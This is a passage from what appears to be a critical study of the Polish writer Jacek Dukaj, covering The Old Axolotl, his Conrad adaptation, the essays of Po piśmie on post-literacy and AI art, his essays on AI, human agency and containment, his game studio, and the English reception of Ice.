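Jacek Dukaj's website sums up the main question as whether the machines saved humans or only a "self-deceiving afterimage". InSoul3 read only the surface currents of the brain, which was enough for a convincing avatar. Another survivor tells Grześ that all the people died 23 days ago. The copies do not learn or sleep, and Grześ feels that some part of him did not get through the scan. Frances Rory, also a copy, asks how he could tell, since there is no standard human to measure him against, like the standard metre once kept at Sèvres. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because nobody needs a standard human to notice that they have stopped learning. But Dukaj also gives reasons to doubt Grześ,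 whose sense of having lost his soul may partly be a software fault. The amateur software he used for his scan causes recurring depression, which a program that simulates dreaming relieves.

The copies later try to recreate humans from a map of their DNA. The genome is right, but it does not fully determine which genes become active and when, and only robots can bring up the children. The new humans learn about the old world from films and take their facial expressions from cartoons. The robots fight a second war, over whether to bring back the body at all. Then some of the new humans have themselves copied and raise children of their own, and each generation is further from the original humans.

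An axolotl is a salamander that breeds while still a larva, though a hormone can force it to turn into an adult. Grześ compares the copying to that hormone, which makes the robots the adult form of humanity. They are far more powerful than the larva, and many of them long to go back.

*Into the Night*, which Netflix launched on 1 May 2020 as its first Belgian original series, keeps little of the novel beyond its opening catastrophe. A NATO soldier hijacks a night flight at Brussels because he knows that sunlight has started killing people, and the passengers fly west to stay in the dark. As in the novel, the deaths spread round the planet from east to west. But nobody is copied into a machine, as people are in the novel, and the passengers have to find fuel and food and deal with conflicts among themselves. Kaliszuk had pointed out that Dukaj avoids the usual story about preventing or surviving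 a disaster, which is the story the series tells. Dukaj kills everyone by the end of the novel's first part, but the series' creator, Jason George, needed characters who could keep running. Dukaj and Bagiński were among the executive producers. A second season followed in 2021, and a Turkish spin-off set on a submarine, *Yakamoz S-245*, in 2022.

### Conrad for readers of 2015

In 2017 Dukaj published *Serce ciemności*, his version of Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*. He calls it a *spolszczenie*, or "Polonisation", rather than a translation. In the interview *Nie zamierzałem zostać „autorem Josepha Conrada”*, he told Rajkowski that he did not want to claim a professional translator's skills or replace the existing versions. He was trying to convey the experiences Conrad intended, even if that meant changing the wording. Because readers change, he dated his text 2015 and said that one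 made on the same principle in 2035 would be significantly different.

One phrase illustrates Dukaj's method. Conrad's narrator says Marlow had "the pose of a Buddha preaching in European clothes", but with no lotus flower. Dukaj writes "ubiór Europejczyka, ale to Budda, Budda minus kwiat lotosu" ("a European's clothes, but it's Buddha, Buddha minus the lotus flower"). Magda Heydel's 2011 Polish translation keeps Conrad's comparison, with Marlow looking "like" a Buddha. Dukaj removes it, so his narrator sees clothes, then Buddha, then a missing flower, in the order the eye might take them in, with hardly a verb to slow the description.

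This is closer to perception, and it suits the aim Conrad stated in an 1897 preface, to use the written word to make readers hear, feel and above all see. But Conrad's narrator is slightly amused by his friend, and a comparison lets him keep a distance that he loses if he simply sees Buddha. Gorliński-Kucik asks whether readers empathise more with Dukaj's version than with earlier ones, but does not answer.

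Dukaj also worked on a virtual-reality version. Conrad's first readers found the jungle overwhelmingly strange, but anyone with a television has now seen hippos and heard drums at night. The plan was therefore to replace the strangeness of another continent with that of another species, using software from the London studio Marshmallow Laser Feast that lets people perceive the world as various animals do. He thought the approach suited few books, because 99 per cent of contemporary literature was either too close to us to need it or too shallow to be worth it, and anything from before the Renaissance was too distant. He admitted to Rajkowski that he had worked out much of this reasoning afterwards, because people kept asking him why he had done it.

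### After Writing

*Po piśmie* (After Writing, 2019) consists of five earlier essays and a title essay of more than 200 pages. In the first essay, from 2013, Dukaj describes three "world wars" between body and mind. The first was fought through religion, the second through philosophy, and the third is being fought through technology, which will let people remake their bodies as they like. The second essay is about the disappearance of work. Dukaj expects a rich economy to support millions of people without jobs, and entertainment to give them the meaning that work used to, much as in "Linia oporu".

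The third essay, a lecture from 2016, is about hope, which needs a gap between "I want" and "I have". Netflix, YouTube and Amazon close the gap by offering people things they had not yet thought of wanting. This is true of films and shoes, but much less so of health, love or a better job, which are what most people hope for.

### Art in the age of artificial intelligence

The fourth essay, *Sztuka w czasach sztucznej inteligencji* (Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, 2017), starts from the work of the German critic Walter Benjamin. In an essay whose final version dates from 1939, Benjamin argued that an original work of art has an "aura" that mechanical copies lack. An actor's performance of Hamlet takes place on one evening in one theatre, while a film is the same wherever it is shown.

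Dukaj thinks that digital technology has abolished this difference. He argues that art reaches people only through their senses, and computers can record whatever reaches the senses, so a performance and a recording differ only in resolution. In his view, people still go to the theatre because booking, travelling and giving up an evening put them into an almost religious state of mind, in which they receive the same sights and sounds differently. The argument leaves out that actors respond to their audience and that a live performance can go wrong, neither of which better resolution supplies.

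Artificial intelligence changes the question from whether a work is a copy to whether a human made it. Dukaj defines AI as knowledge about humans that exists outside them and helps produce and deliver what satisfies their needs, including their need for art. The definition covers spell-checkers, recommendation systems, management procedures and the audience research that Hollywood uses to adjust its films. All these are forms of what he calls the Logos, rationality that works outside human minds, in writing, procedures and machines. The definition describes a streaming service well, but it is a poor description of a program that plays go or proves theorems, which doesn't depend on knowledge of what people want.

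Audiences who suspect a machine behind everything start to value signs of a real person. Dukaj uses this to explain why looking too polished can harm a YouTuber, and why Donald Trump's mistakes helped him against politicians who seemed programmed. But anything outward can be recorded or imitated. He concludes that in the age of AI the only art with an aura is human life as experienced by the person living it. Food comes closest among the ordinary arts because only one person can eat a particular cake, whereas a thousand can touch the same sculpture.

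Dukaj does not expect the demand for authenticity to last. A reader who loves a novel and then learns that a program wrote it can either take back their feelings for the characters or go on believing in them and start to see something human in the program. He thinks people will get used to doing the second. That is plausible for a thriller, but less so for a memoir or a love letter, which matters to the reader because a person meant what it says.

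Dukaj argues that once people accept such art, humanity loses control of its own culture. Humans have always made the culture that shapes them. At first, AI depends on humans to make the works it learns from and to judge its results. Later it learns increasingly from AI-made works and from the reactions of people who grew up with them, and it tests new work on its own models of people. Dukaj compares it to a servant who knows your tastes so well that he brings each dish before you ask, until your taste is no longer yours alone.

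He calls the result *odpodmiotowienie*, the loss of agency, meaning that people's decisions are no longer their own. He considers it inevitable, but the servant example does not show that it is. People also get their tastes from friends, places and accidents, and they look elsewhere when they grow bored with what they are given.

Dukaj is more persuasive about artists. After photography was invented, painters could still paint landscapes, but many no longer saw the point. He expects writers to feel the same when a program can produce novels faster than anyone can read them. Since 2017, machine-made pictures, music and prose have become common, and Zawojski, in *Cztery eseje o kulturze i sztuce w epoce AI* (2025), describes writing with AI as something that is already happening.

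### Speech, writing and direct transfer

The fifth essay, "Live me", connects Conrad with social media. Dukaj uses "live" with a person as its object, so someone who follows a stranger's days online "lives" that stranger, who is meanwhile living somebody else. He lists four ways of passing on an experience. Words give the recipient only symbols to decode. Pictures and film need no decoding but are flat and incomplete. Virtual and augmented reality involve more of the senses. A brain-machine link would bypass the senses and produce the experience in the cortex.

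The title essay turns this list into a history of humankind. Dukaj had begun the argument in a 2010 article, "Za długie, nie przeczytam…" (Too Long, Didn't Read…). According to Kucharczyk, Dukaj observed that hearing and sight evolved over millions of years, while each child has to be taught to read, which physically changes the brain. He also thought that novels were already adapting to readers used to the internet. Stieg Larsson's *Millennium* thrillers, for instance, are cut into short scenes like a television series.

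In *Po piśmie* Dukaj starts from an instinct to share experience. People first shared it through speech. Writing took over when farming and cities produced a surplus that someone had to record, and through it people learned to think in abstractions and follow a chain of logic. The next stage is direct transfer, which passes on the experience itself without symbols. Dukaj calls the resulting culture post-literacy (*postpiśmienność*). Each stage has its own *myślunek*, a way of reasoning, feeling and behaving. People without writing think in verbs and literate people in nouns. Post-literate people will think in adjectives, because they will care most about what an experience is like. They will care much less whether it really happened to anyone, so the line between fiction and fact will fade.

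Dukaj calls the post-literate human a *przeżywacz*, an "experiencer", through whom other people's experiences flow. He compares this to "flow", the state in which someone absorbed in a task loses track of time and self. He does not present it as a decline, and replies that readers who do are judging by the values of writing. He says that IQ scores are falling in the countries furthest into post-literacy, but that IQ itself measures what a literate culture values.

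Post-literacy also undermines the essay on art's conclusion that inner experience keeps its aura because no machine can record it. Direct transfer is a technology for sending inner experience from one mind to another, so this last aura would disappear too.

It is doubtful how direct such a transfer could be. Two brains are wired differently and have different memories, so the same signal would not produce the same experience in both. A machine would have to translate between them, so decoding would still take place, but the recipient would not be aware of it. Kucharczyk notes that the technology so far belongs to futurology.

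Dukaj's claim about what writing did to the mind also needs qualifying, because some of the effects he credits to writing may come from schooling. He says that people without writing find syllogisms close to torture. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school. Schooling helped people explain their reasoning about syllogisms, but knowing the Vai script made little difference.

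His most radical claim is that tools come to use their users. He suggests that literature, a game of references and conventions, is playing the critics, authors and scholars who think they are playing it. Whatever uses people this way "has no intellect, no intention, no will".

A year earlier he had written about such a tool in the story "Imperium chmur" (Empire of Clouds, 2018). Its lighter-than-air metal comes from Bolesław Prus's nineteenth-century novel *The Doll*. Polish exiles share the secret of the metal with Japan, which builds flying warships and becomes an empire, and Poland regains its independence. Kiyoko, a Japanese woman who takes down what one of the Poles says, finds kanji too slow and switches to a script that resembles painting. When she turns her notes back into kanji, their meaning has changed, and the new version works. Neither she nor the Pole can explain why, and people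 keep using the knowledge without understanding it.

Dukaj's claim goes beyond the easily accepted idea that tools change what people do and want, often in ways nobody planned. In the essay on art, he suggests that it is already more honest to say that Hollywood's logic used certain actors and directors to make the latest *Star Wars* film than to say that they used Hollywood. One could test this by asking whether the people involved could have made a noticeably different film and kept their jobs. Sometimes they could, and Dukaj gives no rule for deciding when his description fits. He returns to the loss of agency in his essays of 2021 and 2023.

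### The debate about the book

The critic Michał Tabaczyński objected in the magazine *Dwutygodnik* that Dukaj simplifies the history of writing. He argued that Dukaj treats all literature as storytelling, and the printing press as a sudden revolution when its effects were gradual. Tabaczyński noted that writers were already working in non-linear ways when print was at its height. He also argued that old and new media change each other, as television and the internet have done, rather than the new simply replacing the old, and that people's habits of mind depend on their bodies, sex and social class as well as on writing.

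Gorliński-Kucik accepts some of this but defends Dukaj on several points. He replies that Dukaj knows not all literature is narrative, but considers the linear novel its most influential form. He adds that Dukaj does describe a gradual change, because he treats Netflix series as an intermediate stage, scripted in the old way but moving towards pure experience. These replies are fair, but the answer on social class is weaker. Gorliński-Kucik argues that writing has shaped social conditions too, but if every other cause is treated as an effect of writing, no evidence could count against the theory.

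His main defence is that *Po piśmie* is speculation by a science-fiction writer and should be read the way Lem's essays are. Lem was often wrong about the intermediate steps but right about where technology was heading. Dukaj himself calls the book "a jam session of associations and hypotheses" and says he stole every brick of it from other people. Strachowski, in *Obrazy przyszłości*, thinks the title essay's mix of song lyrics, interviews and reflections suits readers who spend their days on TikTok and Instagram.

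This defence excuses the loose history but not Dukaj's repeated claim that the future he describes is inevitable, because a jam session can only make a future imaginable. Gorliński-Kucik concedes that the book tries to explain too much with one scheme. He still finds it more inspiring than the work of the popular historian Yuval Noah Harari, though Harari is easier to follow. According to Dukaj's website, critics often compare Dukaj with Harari.

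Zawojski objects that Dukaj leaves out a predecessor, the Prague-born philosopher Vilém Flusser. In a book published in German in 1987, 32 years before *Po piśmie*, Flusser asked whether writing had a future, and Dukaj seems to have overlooked it. Dukaj never claimed to be first, but Flusser would have been a useful opponent. Flusser expected the codes of computing and of technical images to replace the alphabet, so that people would have to learn new ways of decoding, whereas Dukaj expects people to stop decoding altogether.

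## Essays on artificial intelligence, games and the English Ice, 2020–2026

After *Po piśmie*, Dukaj continued his argument about agency in short essays for the Kongres Obywatelski (Civic Congress), a Polish public policy forum. He was on its programme council by June 2022, when he asked in *Miasta wirtualnie rozszerzone?* (Virtually Extended Cities?) whether people would eventually, like the characters of "Linia oporu", organise their lives in the digital sphere rather than around physical places. Two other essays deal directly with AI, one about what happens if it works well and the other about what happens if someone uses it to do harm.

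### Does AI end human agency?

The Congress published Dukaj's *Sztuczna inteligencja* in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, and reissued it in February 2022. The full title means "Artificial Intelligence: The End of Our Agency?" Dukaj expects people to lose their agency to AI because it serves them well. He puts aside the usual fears of a malicious machine or of tyrants who control one.

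He dates AI from the invention of speech. He uses "intelligence" to mean the Logos, which is "artificial" because it works outside human minds. Language first turned mental pictures of the world into symbols that people could work on together, so a group could talk through a hunt before going on it. Writing then let symbols exist without anyone thinking them. A clerk could follow written rules for handling figures and get the right answer without knowing what the figures stood for. Machines later took over the clerk's job, and now they also calculate with models of human beings.

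Dukaj is right that people handed over reasoning to procedures long before there were computers, though few people would call a conversation about hunting a form of artificial intelligence, and the hunters understand what they are saying. The long history is misleading mainly about its last step, because a system with a model of a person can adapt its behaviour to that person, whereas bookkeeping rules stay the same whoever applies them.

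Dukaj distinguishes two senses of lost agency. In one, an external model of a person gains power over that person. In the other, external rationality takes over one area of human life after another. His examples of the second include companies where people are replaceable parts in a set of procedures, apps that suggest partners, and gadgets that program sleep. Either can happen without the other. A company can govern thousands of employees through rules without modeling any of them, and an advertiser can model a shopper very well while she still runs the rest of her life herself.

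Dukaj thinks a model has power over people because they know themselves poorly and their behaviour has patterns that make it possible to predict and therefore steer them. He adds that they cannot change these patterns even after learning about them. That goes too far, since some people drink less once they start counting their drinks. A prediction also gives control only to someone who can act on it. A friend may know what you will order in a restaurant without having any influence on it, whereas the owner of a recommendation system can predict your choice and also decide which options you see.

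### Better by what standard?

Dukaj's central claim is that people will give up agency because AI's advice is better than their own judgment. He compares anyone who refuses it to Jaś in a Polish saying, who lets his ears freeze to spite his mother. In his view, people who follow the advice will live longer, richer and happier lives than those who keep their agency. People will remain free in theory to reject it, but they will only make mistakes by doing so. Dukaj expects that after two or three generations everyone will follow AI by reflex, as drivers already follow GPS.

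The comparison with GPS leaves out the choice of destination. A driver makes that choice and GPS finds the route, so anyone can check the advice by the arrival time. Advice on whether to become a nurse or a monk is about the destination itself. Dukaj calls the machine's decision "objectively better" than any the person could make, but does not say by what measure. If he means health or income, researchers can measure the results, but these settle few questions about marriage or vocation. If he means satisfaction, an AI could increase it just by changing what people want. And if people value making their own choices, the advice has to outweigh the loss of those choices before it counts as better.

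He answers the last point by saying that values change too. Nobody can see, touch or taste agency, he argues, so our grandchildren will not miss it and will find the whole question artificial. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the advice is better. Early in the essay he says that whether the process is good or bad depends on the values of the culture we grew up in, and that the process is rapidly changing that culture. On that view, he has no neutral standard for calling anything "objectively" better.

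People also do not always accept better advice. In experiments from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The same researchers later found that people used an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. This fits Dukaj's view that people settle for small and mostly symbolic amounts of control.

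He describes two ways in which people have hidden their loss of agency from themselves since the early twentieth century. They use their freedom in areas that matter less and less, such as fashion or supporting a football club. They also identify with heroes of films, series and computer games who change the world. He expects AI to take over these fictions as well. He says that OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 and others like it are learning to tell more absorbing and addictive stories.

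The word "addictive" fits poorly with the essay's premise that AI does people good. A company can profit from keeping customers in front of a screen when they would be better off asleep, even if it wishes them no harm. Dukaj's argument works only for the systems he describes that give good advice, not for those that just hold people's attention.

He also says that we must already look like automata next to a Polish nobleman of the sixteenth or seventeenth century. But the nobleman lived off serfs who could not leave his land without permission, and the serfs would probably have thought a modern office worker extraordinarily free.

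### A program that votes for its owner

Dukaj allows that people may lose agency in one area and use AI to gain it in another. His example is voting, and he credits the idea to the philosopher Slavoj Žižek and to Harari. Before an election, campaigns bombard voters with memes, fake news and psychological tricks, so that some cannot later explain why they voted as they did. A program has no emotions to manipulate, so if a voter has set it up in advance to match her considered views, its choice may fit them better than her own would.

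Suppose that in January a tenant tells her program that she wants cheaper housing and would pay higher taxes for it. In the week before an October election, many videos about violent crime frighten her into preferring a party that opposes both. The program still votes for the housing party. If she holds her January views again in November, it has protected her from acting on a temporary fear, as Odysseus's sailors protected him by keeping him tied to the mast.

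Dukaj then asks where the voter's deepest convictions can come from if non-human reason makes more and more of the decisions in her life. An AI may have chosen her flat, her city and, for ten years, most of the news she read about both. The program would carry out her January views just as faithfully if an AI had shaped them, so its accuracy does not show that the views are her own. Anyone who wanted her vote would also do better to influence her in January than in October. Or they could feed the program false information about the parties, and its lack of emotions would not protect it.

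This is the best objection in the essay, but Dukaj uses it only against the voting program. It is a stronger objection to his claim about better advice, because people whose preferences come from AI will approve of what AI recommends.

But it is too strong as an argument that agency must disappear. People got their political views from parents, priests and newspapers long before AI, and if outside influence were enough to destroy agency, they would never have had any. It seems more useful to ask whether the tenant can find out what shaped her views, hear the other side from a source outside the system, and change the program's instructions. By that test, agency is a matter of degree and depends partly on how people design and regulate the systems, so its loss is less inevitable than Dukaj says.

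### The containment problem

Two years later, in *Uratować ludzkość czy zachować wartości?* (Save Humanity or Preserve Our Values?), Dukaj turned to the dangers of AI and the containment problem, which is how to stop a dangerous technology from spreading once it exists as copyable information. Only a state has the resources to build nuclear weapons, and it is hard to build them secretly. But Dukaj thinks that a first-year student of organic chemistry will soon be able to buy a simple genetic-engineering kit online and, with AI's help, make a virus in a garage that could kill billions. The AI itself can also be copied, because it is a program and therefore pure information.

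He writes that the only sensible answers so far assume a world government with practically totalitarian power, able to watch everyone on Earth and intervene anywhere at once. Humanity would have to either give up its freedom and most of its democracy or keep its values and risk extinction.

Dukaj doubts that democracies can overcome these dangers by persuasion. Sacrifices for the common good fall much harder on some countries than on others, and he asks how anyone could explain to a billion Indians that they are not allowed to grow rich the way the North did. To understand the dangers, voters would have to follow long chains of cause and effect, and post-literacy is making that harder. They also no longer trust others to draw the conclusions for them. He finds no arrangement that would both preserve democratic rules and make everyone accept the sacrifices.

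The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a partial counterexample. Every country has ratified this treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although few voters could explain the chemistry. Poorer countries got more time to comply and money from richer ones, the sort of remedy Dukaj dismisses as naive. But countries gave up little because manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a government that gave up powerful AI would lose much more.

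The example of the student's virus supports a world government less than it first appears to, because the student needs more than information. Someone has to sell the DNA, and the seller can check orders against known pathogens. AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, and governments can watch for outbreaks and prepare vaccines. But a really new virus might pass the seller's check, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Dukaj asks what safeguards would rule such attacks out, and perhaps only total surveillance would come close. However, governments can make an attack much less likely without watching everyone.

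DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set out nearly the same dilemma in *The Coming Wave*, published a few months before Dukaj's essay, and used the same term. Suleyman looked for a narrow path between catastrophe and a surveillance state, and proposed ten steps, including audits of AI systems, control of key supplies such as advanced chips, and international alliances. These steps may not be enough, but Dukaj doesn't discuss such measures. By late 2026 the European Union had its AI Act, and the Council of Europe had opened a treaty on AI for signature, but no international body had the power to inspect AI systems everywhere or to stop anyone from developing them.

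A world government would not guarantee survival either. Dukaj observes that societies used to face such choices separately. Some kept their values and usually perished, while others adapted, but humanity now gets a single bet, as in roulette. That is also a reason not to rely entirely on one government whose mistakes no outsider could correct.

Dukaj's essays of 2021 and 2023 are hard to reconcile. In 2021 he wrote that people would gradually lose their agency and that later generations would not mind. By 2023 he treated agency as something people could still decide to keep, and called the choice a "tragic situation" like those in Greek theatre. He also gave more weight to the owners of technology. In the earlier essay he denied that Big Tech's ill will explained the process, but in the later one he described wealth and power gathering in an ever narrower circle and "the lords of Silicon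 Valley" easily influencing governments. He does not say that he changed his mind, but he had clearly become more concerned about who would be in control.

His latest remarks on AI are much milder. Gamereactor's *From the book to the video game* is an interview from a games conference in Madeira, after *Ice* had come out in English. In it, Dukaj says AI will make film-like storytelling in games cheaper and let small studios build open worlds where players create their own stories. He prefers the open worlds because, he says, only games can offer "this type of agency". In 2021 he had counted games among the pastimes that hide the loss of agency. The two views are compatible, since a game may be a good substitute for the agency people lack elsewhere, but by the time of the interview he was in the business of making games.

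### Nolensum and Dukaj Games

In December 2023 Dukaj was president of Nolensum, a technology company that was developing *Hardware Dreams*, a computer game based on *The Old Axolotl*. According to dukaj.pl, he is now the main shareholder and executive director of Dukaj Games, which plans to release its first game, *The Cathedral*, in 2028. Dukaj Games is probably a separate company rather than Nolensum renamed, since GRYOnline.pl's *Jacek Dukaj wchodzi do gamedevu inaczej niż Sapkowski* describes it as recently created. It is unclear what happened to *Hardware Dreams*.

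In a headline, GRYOnline.pl contrasted Dukaj's move into game development with Sapkowski's. Sapkowski sold the game rights to *The Witcher* to CD Projekt. Dukaj told Gamereactor that he had received so many proposals for games that he decided to make them himself and keep control of the result.

He also said that he had long built his fictional worlds from sets of rules, as game designers do. His example was "Irrehaare", an early story about people trapped in virtual reality. He thought it came out ten years before *The Matrix*, but the gap must be shorter, because he published his first story in 1990 and the film dates from 1999.

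Dukaj calls *The Cathedral* "quite a traditional and small game", in which the player will follow a path through a series of places and tasks, though he says he prefers open worlds. He cares less about the plot than about how the player's emotions change. The main character passes through stages of grief and redemption and finds some peace of mind at the end. This sounds more comforting than the original story, where Father Lavone's peace may be a symptom of the building's effect on his brain. The cathedral's look is partly based on Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona, which had impressed Dukaj when he wrote the story.

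The studio is also testing a mathematical prototype of a mobile puzzle in which players set the starting conditions for a crystogen structure and watch it grow. Another game, *Astromancer*, will use "Oko potwora", the story about the wrecked ships and the valuable sculpture. Dukaj's website lists the story's first edition as a separate book under May 2026.

### Ice in English

Head of Zeus, a Bloomsbury imprint, published Ursula Phillips's translation of *Ice* in November 2025, eighteen years after the original. She and Dukaj discussed it at the British Library on 6 November. Stanley Bill, who had translated *The Old Axolotl*, chaired the event. *Jacek Dukaj and Ursula Phillips discuss Ice in London*, on dukaj.pl, records the discussion.

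Phillips spent seven years translating *Ice*, according to Culture.pl. The Polish Book Institute's *Jacek Dukaj at the Edinburgh International Book Festival* (2026) gives ten, perhaps counting the wait for publication. She had to find English equivalents for the book's many archaisms and invented words. She translated the Lute, for instance, as "gleissen", which suggests both glaciers and glistening. Lunan writes in *Ice by Jacek Dukaj* that the gleissen differ from the monsters of older science fiction because people feel compelled to touch the living ice, which absorbs them and pulls them apart as it expands.

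In *The Guardian*, Adam Roberts chose *Ice* as one of the five best science-fiction books of the year and called it "a marvellous ice-palace of a novel". *New Scientist* recommended the book, which is about 1,200 pages long, to readers "unafraid of a long and challenging read". Polskie Radio's *Sci-fi novel by Polish writer Jacek Dukaj praised in UK* (2025) collects this and other praise. A Polish public broadcaster is likely to select favourable comments, but *The Guardian* made its own decision to list the book.

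Dukaj had won two more foreign prizes since the European Union Prize for Literature, and the English edition of *Ice* received a translation award and several nominations.

| Year | Prize | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Magnesia Litera (Czech), translated literature | *Ice* won |
| 2023 | European Science Fiction Society, best author | Dukaj won |
| 2026 | Found in Translation Award | Phillips won for *Ice* |
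| 2026 | British Book Awards, science fiction and fantasy | *Ice* shortlisted |
| 2026 | Locus Award, translated novel | *Ice* a finalist |
| 2026 | EBRD Literature Prize | *Ice* one of three finalists |

The Found in Translation Award, given for the year's best English translation of Polish literature, is the least independent sign of success in Britain. Three of the four jurors ran or helped to run Polish state cultural institutes, according to the Polish Cultural Institute's *Ursula Phillips wins the 2026 Found in Translation Award* (2026). One was Grzegorz Jankowicz, who had praised *Wroniec* as a critic and now directs the Polish Book Institute. But Phillips was not an odd choice, since she had also won in 2015, for a novel by Zofia Nałkowska.

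The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) gives its prize to fiction translated from the languages of countries where it invests. The jury's chair, Maya Jaggi, praised *Ice* as a "sci-fi epic that transcends genre" (dukaj.pl, *Ice in the final of the EBRD Literature Prize 2026!*). Jaggi also stressed that the novel is about Poles living under Russian colonial rule, a subject that the science-fiction label can hide. The prize went to *People and Trees*, a trilogy by the Azerbaijani writer Akram Aylisli (The Arthub, *Azerbaijani's Aylisli's 'People and Trees*, 2026).
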